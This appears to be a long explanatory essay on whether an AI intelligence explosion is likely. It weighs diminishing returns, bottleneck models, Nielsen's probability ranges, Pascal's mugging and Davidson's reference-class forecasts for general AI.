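In the simplest model, diminishing returns prevent self-acceleration only if r, the returns to research, falls below 1. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. That puts r at roughly 5, well above the threshold, so the believer's own equation allows an explosion even with an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. There was no explosion in chips because the research was done by people rather than by faster chips, and they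 needed new factories for each generation.

In farming, by contrast, research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. If yields rose by about half over that period (an assumed figure), the same calculation gives an r of at most about 0.9, and the slowdown in growth suggests the true value was lower. Showing that ideas get harder to find therefore does not settle the matter, because a skeptic also has to show that they get harder fast enough in AI research itself, where the estimates lie closer to the threshold.

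In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam gives an example of diminishing returns. Suppose the ability required to design a mind rises with the square of that mind's intelligence, and a team of people builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. This AI can design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor can design one only 19% more intelligent than itself, and the gains keep shrinking. However many generations follow, none will be more than twice as intelligent as the first AI.

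The ceiling in this example comes from assuming that each generation inherits no research from earlier ones. If research accumulates, the ceiling disappears and intelligence grows with the square root of total research effort, so r is 0.5. An AI that does its own research then improves by the same absolute amount each year. That is not a takeoff, so Naam's conclusion still holds. But it depends on his assumption that the effort required grows with the square of intelligence, which he based on an analogy with other computations and did not measure in AI research.

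### Thorstad's objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad, who thinks the burden of proof lies with believers, also examines their arguments for sustained growth. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, by pointing to the gap between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were most plentiful, so it cannot show that returns hold up over a long series of machines.

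The example also uses design ability in place of intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Restating the thesis in terms of design ability alone does not help much, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between him and an average person was small. These objections defeat the example, but the thesis could still be true.

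Bostrom suggested that AI might stay easy to improve because engineers could streamline the first computer copy of a brain, give an AI more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but too modest to produce an intelligence explosion. An AI that absorbed the whole Library of Congress would learn only what humanity already knows. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight, or a shift to general reasoning, might bring rapid gains. Thorstad replies that this repeats the believer's hope without adding evidence.

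Bostrom's fastest model requires recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, to fall in inverse proportion to intelligence. As an illustration, he supposed that a system's capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law plus software progress. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since chip research had grown eighteenfold. He is right, but the correction changes less than he suggests. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the same years, so each added transistor still took far less effort. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's model would still produce an intelligence explosion with the corrected figures.

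His other, more damaging objection is that intelligence probably does not grow in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If every equal step in intelligence takes ten times the computing power of the last, the explosion in Bostrom's model does not happen.

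But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, each 400-point lead multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Research output is the relevant quantity for the Singularity, and chess ratings are weak evidence of how it grows with computing power. The objection also does little to rule out an explosion in the number of AI workers, because twice the computing power runs twice as many copies of an AI even if none of them becomes smarter.

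### The weakest link

Suppose that a job takes ten hours and AI learns to do nine of them instantly, while the last hour still needs a person. The job now takes one hour, so it runs ten times faster. If AI speeds up the nine hours only a hundredfold, the job takes 1.09 hours and runs 9.2 times faster. Further improvements to the AI can add almost nothing. In general, if a share h of the work stays at human pace and the rest runs s times faster,

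overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

and the limit, however large s becomes, is 1/h. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Thorstad takes the nine-tenths example from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) and applies it to the parts of an algorithm. If nine-tenths of the component processes become faster and the others cannot, the algorithm as a whole runs at most ten times faster.

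This calculation does not let anyone use more of the fast work to save some of the slow work. In practice people often can. A researcher short of time to think about which experiment to run might simply run all of them. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If an input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, users increase their use of it relative to the other by about σ%. Let F be the amount of fast, automated input and H the amount of slow, human input, both starting at 1, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A standard formula for output is

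output = (0.9·F^ρ + 0.1·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula gives exactly the result for the ten-hour job. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F^0.9 × H^0.1. The table shows the factor by which output rises if H stays at 1 and F grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | F × 10 | F × 100 | F × 1,000 | F without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
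| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 46 | 219 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 501 | no ceiling |

The weakest-link argument holds only if the elasticity is well below 1 and the slow part is not tiny. Skeptics sometimes treat any elasticity below 1 as enough, because it produces a ceiling, but at 0.8 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter.

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the same idea to the whole economy. When one task becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the remaining tasks take up a larger share. Machines multiplied farm output, for example, and farming shrank to a small part of rich economies. Growth then depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. This helps explain why two centuries of automation have not produced explosive growth. In later work on weak links, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model of the US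 economy in which automation does speed up growth, but slowly, because output still depends on the tasks that people do.

Weak links can affect quality as well as speed. Thorstad points to Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which the contributions of a project's parts multiply. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the project succeeds about 90% of the time. If one step drops to 50%, the project succeeds about 46% of the time, and improving the other nine can't raise that above 50%. An AI that does most of a research project brilliantly and one part badly could therefore be much less useful than its average ability suggests.

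### What could keep AI from getting smarter

Physical limits are the most certain obstacle, but they are the least useful for predicting timing. Thorstad notes that transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that packing in more of them creates dangerous heat, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. These limits mainly affect chips. Software could still improve on existing machines unless researchers are already close to the best possible algorithms, and nobody knows how close they are.

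Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital contracts, made the general version of this argument. He accepted that computers can help improve computers and that the resulting growth may look exponential, or even faster, for a time. But he argued that under known physics, computing is limited by the number of particles within reach. That number can grow at most with the cube of time, like the volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light, so all such curves must bend into S-curves.

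Believers can reply, as Kurzweil did to Allen and Greaves, that new technologies replace exhausted ones. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, drew hardware progress as a line on top of the curves of individual technologies. The reply holds as long as new technologies keep arriving. Szabo's limit means they must eventually stop, but it is so far above present machines that it allows many more doublings.

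Szabo's point about data is more useful for the coming years. He argued that a learning system can learn about the real world only as well as its data or simulations represent it. After about twenty years of using genetic programming, which breeds programs by trial and selection, one leading researcher had found about twenty useful inventions, mostly electronic circuits, which computers simulate well. Attempts to make such programs evolve their own code failed because the only way to tell whether a change helped was to run the new program. Szabo concluded that progress would be large where simulation is good and small elsewhere, with no runaway growth.

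The data problem takes another form for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They learn from human writing, and people have produced only a finite amount of it. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of data, with a small exponent. If the exponent is 0.1, ten times as much text cuts the error by only about a fifth. Thorstad notes that in the leading versions of these scaling laws, a shortage of one input, such as data, can limit the gains from the others.

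Developers can partly escape this by having an AI attempt problems whose answers a computer can check. Programming and mathematics have an almost unlimited supply of these, so the data argument is fairly weak against an AI that writes better code. It is stronger against an AI that must judge which research direction will succeed, because the answer may be known only after a large and expensive experiment. Szabo's point about self-modifying programs also applies to AI research wherever small experiments fail to predict the results of large ones.

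Such experiments also take time. Suppose each new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, so a company can produce at most four a year, however fast its automated researchers think. Efficiency would roughly double in a year if each generation were 20% more efficient than the last, and would rise sixteenfold if each were twice as efficient. So a minimum training time rules out an explosion within days, but it cannot rule out one within a few years unless the gain per generation is also small.

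### What could keep smarter AI from changing the world

Even an excellent drug designed by an AI cures no one until patients take it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI's effects will be slow. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt those products. They expect adoption to be only as fast as people and institutions change, and slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine.

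The weakest-link formula applies here too. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory research followed by eight years of trials and official review (invented figures). If AI did the research instantly, patients would wait eight years instead of twelve, which is only 1.5 times as fast. But the number of drugs entering trials each year could rise by much more than that if hospitals can find enough patients and doctors. The first of these drugs would still take eight years to reach patients, but many would then arrive each year. People who make bottleneck arguments often overlook this difference between how long each project takes and how many can be in progress at once.

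Factories and laws cause delays for different reasons. A chip plant takes years to build because many people and machines have to do physical work in sequence. A licensing rule causes delay because a government chose to impose it, and a government at war or in a race with a rival could drop the rule or make it stricter.

Someone can accept all these obstacles and still expect an intelligence explosion. An AI company can immediately use its own models, even to rewrite their training code, without waiting for hospitals or other businesses to adopt them. Systems far beyond human ability might therefore appear before hospitals and factories have changed much. Someone else might expect AI to stall near human level because of data or computing limits, but still spread quickly and raise economic growth for decades. Slow adoption in ordinary firms is therefore evidence against rapid economic change,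 but it counts only weakly against fast progress inside AI companies.

### Ways around a bottleneck

Believers often reply that people find substitutes for scarce inputs, and the history of computing hardware supports them. AI developers short of chips can look for algorithms that need fewer computations, and those short of text can generate problems to train models on. But finding a substitute usually takes time, and an input that industry could replace over twenty years may be indispensable over twenty months. The reply is therefore stronger for a Singularity that unfolds over decades than for one that takes a year or two.

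They also reply that automation will reach the slow steps. If the human share of a job falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from 10-fold to 100-fold. If that share halves every year, the maximum doubles every year, so a process can keep accelerating even if it always has a bottleneck. This argument works for steps that are slow because people do them, such as writing reports, reviewing code or choosing the next experiment, but not for steps that depend on an inherently slow process. No amount of intelligence lets a doctor observe a drug's ten-year side effects in a month, although a good enough simulation might make some of that waiting unnecessary.

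The believers' simplest reply is that a bottleneck may slow growth without preventing a very large change. Thorstad writes in one place that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth and in another that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The weakest-link arithmetic supports only the first claim. If a tenth of AI research stays at human pace, the rest of the argument still allows ten years of progress in one. The speed-up would stay below threefold only if more than a third of the work stayed at human pace and could not be replaced.

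Skeptics have a good answer, however, if they combine the bottleneck with diminishing returns. Suppose that AI raises effective research effort tenfold and a human bottleneck then keeps it from rising further. In the feedback equation, take λ = 1 and β = 1, so that each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain twice as hard. Progress starts at ten times its old pace but slows as efficiency rises, and returns to the old pace once efficiency has grown tenfold. If efficiency used to double every 12 months, the speedup lasts about 16 months and achieves what would have taken about 40 at the old pace. After that, progress falls below its old pace unless people can add more research effort.

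## The case for confidence in neither side

Each side's case depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, mainly the returns to AI research and how easily other inputs can replace a scarce one. Some writers conclude that nobody is entitled to much confidence either way. They can argue this without settling the technical questions, because they ask what could justify a very high or very low probability.

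### Belief and disbelief as acts of faith

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) argued in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that people who expect a Singularity within a century are fideists, meaning that they believe with little or no evidence. They compared the Singularity with the miracles of Christianity, noting that both are momentous, unseen and remote in time, though they did not think the Singularity supernatural.

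Bringsjord and his co-authors base their standard of justification on a nine-point scale by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which runs from "certainly false" to "certain". At the midpoint, a rational person would bet neither for nor against a claim. The levels above it are "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain". They allow two ways to justify belief in a momentous, unseen event. A person can have a logically valid argument in which every premise is at least probable, or can perceive the event directly and perhaps reason validly from there. They call anyone who believes without either a fideist.

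They then applied the standard to Chalmers's argument, which moves from human-level AI to superhuman AI and on to AI far beyond that. The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. They held that the first premise, that there will be human-level AI, is not beyond reasonable doubt, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. They also saw no sign that human-level AI was approaching. In 2012 a sharp toddler used language better than any machine, and no program could turn the simple mathematical functions given to beginning students into working code. They doubted that the premises were even probable, partly because AI had made so little progress in the two thousand years since Aristotle's logic, though they conceded that "this isn't much of an argument". They also said that believers had never explained what a superhuman mind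 could compute that a human mind could not. But they stressed that a belief held on faith may still be true.

The observations from 2012 are badly out of date. AI systems now converse fluently and write working code, so the first premise is much better supported than it was then. This progress is weaker evidence for the last premise, which is about how far machines can improve on their own designs.

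Someone could also meet the standard and still believe something that is probably false. If three independent premises each have a 60% chance of being true, each is probable, but the chance that all three are true is only 22%. And the criticism does not apply to a believer who gives the Singularity a 20% chance, since that person is not asserting that it will happen. In a reply printed with the chapter, Vinge objected that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics. He thought people planning for an uncertain future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

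Firm disbelief has similar trouble meeting the standard. A skeptic would need a valid argument, with every premise at least probable, that no Singularity will happen within a century. The claim that minds can do more than computers would be a weak premise. Chalmers saw little reason to accept it in *The Singularity: A Reply*, and pointed out that if brains do have such powers, engineers might build machines that use the same natural processes. A skeptic who relies on a bottleneck has to show that the scarce input will probably stay scarce for a hundred years, which nobody can observe either.

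Skeptics can answer that only people who predict a momentous event need special proof. This is a fair reason to give the singularity a low probability, but near-certainty that it won't happen requires either a known obstacle or a long record of similar predictions that failed.

### A range from 0.2% to 73%

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen (2011) worked out how low and how high a sensible estimate of its probability could go. He divided the prediction into three steps, each possible only if the previous one happens, so the probability of the Singularity is the product of their conditional probabilities. For each step, he gave the range that a reasonable person might defend and a narrower range for someone of moderate views, rather than arguing for a particular value.

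| Step | Reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Computers reach human-level intelligence within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| If so, they rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| If so, the world becomes unrecognisable | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

Nielsen based these limits on what is known about overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thought anyone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance would need a deep insight into how human thought works and how it differs from computing, and he doubted that anyone had one. He considered a 99% estimate equally hard to defend, because some unknown physical effect might make intelligence very difficult to engineer, and because he saw at least a few percent chance of a major setback to civilisation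 within the century.

The top of Nielsen's range is about 365 times the bottom. He considered both ends extreme, because someone would have to be as pessimistic or as optimistic as possible at every step to reach them. But he found even the bottom striking, because a 1-in-500 chance of an event this large is hard to ignore.

Progress since 2011 has narrowed the range less than one might expect, because most of the disagreement was always about what happens after human-level AI arrives. For someone who now takes human-level AI this century for granted, the first step has a probability of 100%, and the range becomes 2% to 81%.

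The lower limit also depends on how Nielsen divided the prediction. If he had split each step in two and set a minimum of 10% for each of the six resulting steps, the bottom of the range would have been one in a million. A limit that seems cautious for one step can therefore produce an extremely confident estimate for the whole.

### Required steps and sufficient routes

Suppose that a Singularity requires five independent things to happen, and that each has a 70% chance. The chance of all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Suppose instead that any one of five independent developments would be enough, and that each has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. So someone who thinks every step is likely can give a Singularity less than half the probability given by someone who thinks every route is unlikely.

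Skeptics can use the same arithmetic. If each of five independent obstacles has a 30% chance of preventing a Singularity, the chance that at least one does is 83%. This is the 17% calculation restated, with each required step described as the absence of an obstacle. Believers tend to list routes and skeptics tend to list obstacles, and the longer either list gets, the further it moves the total toward its author's view.

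Both totals change a great deal if the items on the list are linked. In the middle column below, conditions are favourable half the time. Each required step has a 90% chance of success in favourable conditions, and each route has a 20% chance. In unfavourable conditions, those chances fall to 50% and zero, so the averages are still 70% and 10%. In the last column, the items all succeed or fail together.

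| | Independent | Partly linked | Fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five required steps, 70% each | 17% | 31% | 70% |
| Five sufficient routes, 10% each | 41% | 34% | 10% |

In AI research, the steps toward a singularity are probably strongly linked, as are the different routes to it. For example, if small experiments predict the results of large ones, several steps become more likely at once. Several routes would also fail together if greater intelligence helped research much less than believers expect.

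People who estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its required steps often get a result that is too low. They include unnecessary steps, or they estimate each step's probability from present conditions instead of assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. Nielsen avoided the second mistake in principle by using conditional probabilities, but it is difficult to imagine correctly a world in which the earlier steps have happened.

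People who list routes can make the opposite mistake. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, moderate probabilities tend to sound reasonable, so a long list of routes can produce a very high total without any single number seeming wrong. People rarely calculate this total openly. More often they say that an event could happen in many ways, and leave the impression that it is likely.

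Neither form of argument is a fallacy in itself. But an estimate of 17% or 41% means little until its author has explained why the steps are necessary or the routes sufficient, and how much they depend on one another.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some estimates are far outside Nielsen's range because they come from a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why such numbers deserve less trust than they seem to. A calculation gives the probability of an event if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of the event itself, one also has to count the cases in which the argument is flawed:

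P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

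A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low. One statistical study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make serious mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

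Ord and colleagues also examined the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven. An influential analysis put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than 1 in 500 million per year, using an argument of about thirty steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Earlier analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe its destruction. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they got an even lower risk. Finding a flaw in an argument therefore shows that its risk estimate was unreliable, but not that the true risk is higher.

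The same problem affects more extreme probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10^40. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify a probability that low.

Ord and colleagues note that the argument works equally well against the extremely high probabilities that believers give. Roodman assumed his equation was correct when he calculated a tiny probability that growth never explodes. If the equation has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and growth in that case has an even chance of never exploding, the probability of no explosion rises from 1 in 10^69 to 5%. Similarly, suppose a skeptic's bottleneck model gives a Singularity a one-in-a-million chance. If the model has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a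 Singularity in that case has a 10% chance, the overall probability is about 0.5%, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

This reasoning does not determine what to believe if the model fails. The 10% in the skeptic's example is a prior, and a different prior would change the answer in proportion. Small probabilities can still be legitimate. Lottery operators calculate them correctly because they understand the mechanism and have watched it work many times. Skeptics can also reduce the uncertainty by finding several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail before the conclusion lost its support. Diminishing returns and slow experiments are partly independent arguments, but both depend on the assumption that automated research will resemble past research.

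### A score that comes too late

Extreme estimates would matter less if events soon corrected them. In a structured debate about AI, the typical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other. Suppose two forecasters hold these estimates. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, the likelihood ratio is only 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1 in favour of the low forecaster. Anyone who had trusted the two equally would then favour the low one by 56% to 44%. If the high forecaster's risk was spread evenly over the years from 2026, reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would favour the low forecaster by only about 1.07 to 1.

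If the catastrophe happens, the ratio is 0.20/0.0012, or about 167 to 1 in favour of the high forecaster. Evidence that strong would convince almost anyone, but it would come too late to help.

The more likely result can also mislead. Even if the true chance of catastrophe is 20%, there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe will happen by 2100. That outcome would slightly favour a forecaster who said 0.12%, which is too low by a factor of more than a hundred. A forecast of 0.12% will therefore probably look right whether or not it was a good estimate, and a forecaster who correctly says 20% will probably look like an alarmist.

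### Pascal's mugging

People have to decide how much to prepare for a Singularity even if nobody can rule it out or test its probability in time. Chalmers argued that even a 1% chance of a Singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. This sounds modest, but critics worry that if a small, untestable probability can justify action whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can demand action by describing higher stakes.

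Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He was concerned that a claim's promised payoff can grow much faster than its probability shrinks, because adding a few symbols to a number can make it vastly larger. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal, who is committed to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet.

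The usual reply is that the Singularity is not a case of Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues this about AI disasters, whose claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Even the lowest probability in Nielsen's range is 20 trillion times the one Pascal gives to the mugger's promise. The paper also compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning against the launch. People who manage risks often have to rely on rough and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

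This reply is strong when applied to the event itself, but the value of an action depends on the chance that the action changes the outcome, which can be much smaller. If a Singularity has a 1% chance and a particular research project has a one-in-a-million chance of making it go better, the relevant probability is one in a hundred million. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a new version of the dialogue on this kind of number. Its mugger relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and a minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic. Chalmers's proposal avoids most of this difficulty because it is cheap, and because nobody can judge whether such thinking would help until some people have done it. A proposal to spend a large part of the world's income on the same grounds would need much better evidence that the spending would work.

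Another reply concerns claims with no plausible mechanism. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answered that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Believers have proposed a mechanism for AI, so the risks need not cancel. People can still disagree about which action reduces the danger. A careful company that slows down might make everyone safer or let a careless rival take the lead.

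The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more general defence, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. Roughly, the more people someone claims a single decision will affect, the lower the probability one should give the claim, because very few people can be in such a position. Yudkowsky objected that this could make people dismiss claims that are probable enough to deserve attention. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger in the street offers to save an astronomical number of lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone who had given the offer a small enough prior probability would have to go on believing it was bogus even after seeing this. A rule strict enough to reject every such offer would also leave a skeptic unable to recognise a Singularity already under way.

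### How much depends on the answer?

Noah Smith, who writes about economics, doubts that the dispute deserves so much attention. Introducing Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, he called himself agnostic about the Singularity and said he expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without it. In November, he argued that AI had gone from failing at simple addition to solving mathematical problems that had defeated human experts in about three years, and that nobody counted this as an intelligence explosion. If steady progress continues, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even without such an explosion.

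He also argued that winning the debate would not give people much more control. If an explosion begins once AI reaches some threshold, halving the pace of progress might move it from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he did not think governments could arrange one. The economic effects might not depend on an explosion. Earlier technologies such as electricity brought a temporary burst of rapid productivity growth to an industry once they became useful enough to adopt there. Steadily improving AI could therefore cause sudden changes in one industry after another.

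Smith had earlier written, in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026), that machines smarter than people had certainly arrived and yet "the world remains much the same". The two views are compatible if adopting AI is not yet profitable in most industries. But they show that AI can improve radically without radically changing the world, and this might remain true under steady progress. An explosion could also bring kinds of technology that steady progress would not produce for generations. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) had written that people wondering what a godlike AI would do are like ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. If the outcome is that hard to foresee, it is also hard to be sure that the two futures would be much alike.

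His argument is strongest against people who ignore AI because they doubt the Singularity, and much weaker on questions of timing. A safety programme that takes ten years to build could be ready for the AI of 2040 but would be useless against an intelligence explosion in 2028, and five extra years would matter a great deal to the people building it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published the same month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave superintelligence a substantial chance, though below 50%, of arriving in 2027. He considered a plan bad if it needed more time than that, or if it assumed the crucial events would come in 2027 and had no fallback if they came later.

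## Which past events should guide the forecast

A believer who starts at 30% and a skeptic who starts at 2% disagree before either has looked at the latest AI models. People usually defend a starting probability by counting how often similar events have happened. The set of cases they count is a reference class, and the frequency within it is the base rate. The Singularity has no close precedent, so its base rate depends heavily on which past events count as similar.

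### The reference class problem

Suppose a doctor wants to estimate the chance that a 70-year-old marathon runner will live another twenty years. Survival rates differ between 70-year-olds, marathon runners and people from her town, and she belongs to all three groups, so the doctor has to choose which rate to use. A group that matched her in every detail wouldn't help, because she would be its only member.

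Philosophers usually treat this problem as an objection to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class of cases. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that versions of the rival theories also face it, including versions of the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Other versions seem to avoid it, but Hájek thought they leave unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. So believers and skeptics still have to choose a class even if they call their starting numbers personal priors.

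The doctor can look for records of other elderly runners, but forecasters have no past Singularities to study. They have to use events that resemble one in some ways and differ in others.

### What each side counts

Believers often start from the two great shifts in growth, farming and industry, each of which made the economy grow many times faster. Two such events in roughly 12,000 years is a rate of 1 in 6,000 per year, or about a 1.2% chance of another by 2100. But a year in the Stone Age brought far less new technology than a year does now. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, assumed instead that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, and arrived at about 1 in 130 per year today. At that rate, the chance of another shift by 2100 is about 44%, though the estimate is based on the same two events.

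Skeptics object that two cases are very few, and Davidson conceded that there may be no past development as important as general AI would be. Farming also took thousands of years to spread and industry took generations, so another shift of that kind could happen without a sudden break.

Skeptics more often compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which nearly every industry eventually uses. Fisher and Severini note that economists often put AI in this class. These technologies took decades to spread, and growth in the richest countries stayed steady while they did, so this comparison gives a base rate of zero for a Singularity. Believers reply that AI, unlike electricity, can help design better versions of itself. Steam power also complicates this comparison, because it was a general-purpose technology that helped bring about the industrial revolution,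 one of the believers' two precedents.

Another reference class is failed predictions that the world would end or a new one would begin. Some closely resemble predictions of the Singularity. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Skeptics can fairly ask why today's believers should do better than Adams.

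A reference class made up of failed predictions has a success rate of zero by definition. A fair class would include every prediction of radical change, including those that came true, such as the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Davidson suggested listing technologies that people predicted between 1850 and 1920 that seemed crazy at the time, then counting how many arrived. He left this for future research, although the result would be one of the most useful base rates.

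He also considered whether his own method would make the arrival of the Messiah look too likely. He thought not, because no serious research field is working on it and people have been waiting for much longer. Humans also prove that general intelligence is physically possible, which helps the case for general AI, but no comparable example shows that an intelligence explosion can happen.

Davidson considered a fourth class the most relevant: ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the list's bias towards successes, he estimated a 25% chance that a project of this kind succeeds in its first hundred years. A more optimistic reading gave 50% in the first fifty years. Skeptics can answer that general AI may be much harder than anything on the list, or may be a large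 collection of separate problems. The rarity of transformative technologies also limits how generous the estimate can be. If scientists are pursuing ten at once, and the world gets fewer than one every twenty years, most can't have a high chance of arriving soon.

### Davidson's forecast for general AI

To turn such classes into a forecast, Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort is going into AI research and whether general AI exists yet. Davidson defined general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability the isolated person should give to its arrival by 2036.

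A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. By 2020, AI researchers had worked for 64 years without achieving general AI. If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of success would be 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance in their first year and 91% in their first ten. If each month counted as an attempt instead, the ten-year figure would be 99%.

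Davidson therefore used a more general rule:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, and n is the number of failures so far. Davidson called v the number of virtual successes, and it determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. A large v suits someone who is confident from the start about how hard the problem is. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. The forecaster also has to choose a starting date and decide what counts as one trial.

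With N = 300, v = 1 and one trial per year from 1956, the chance of success in the year after 2020 is 1/364. The chance of failing for 16 years in a row is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

so the chance of general AI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

In this calculation, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364. The decades of unfulfilled promises of general AI that skeptics point to are therefore fairly weak evidence. A very low forecast has to come mainly from the belief, held before anyone tried, that the task would take many centuries.

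The table shows how the 2036 forecast depends on the first-year chance and the starting date, with v still equal to 1.

| Chance in the first year | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

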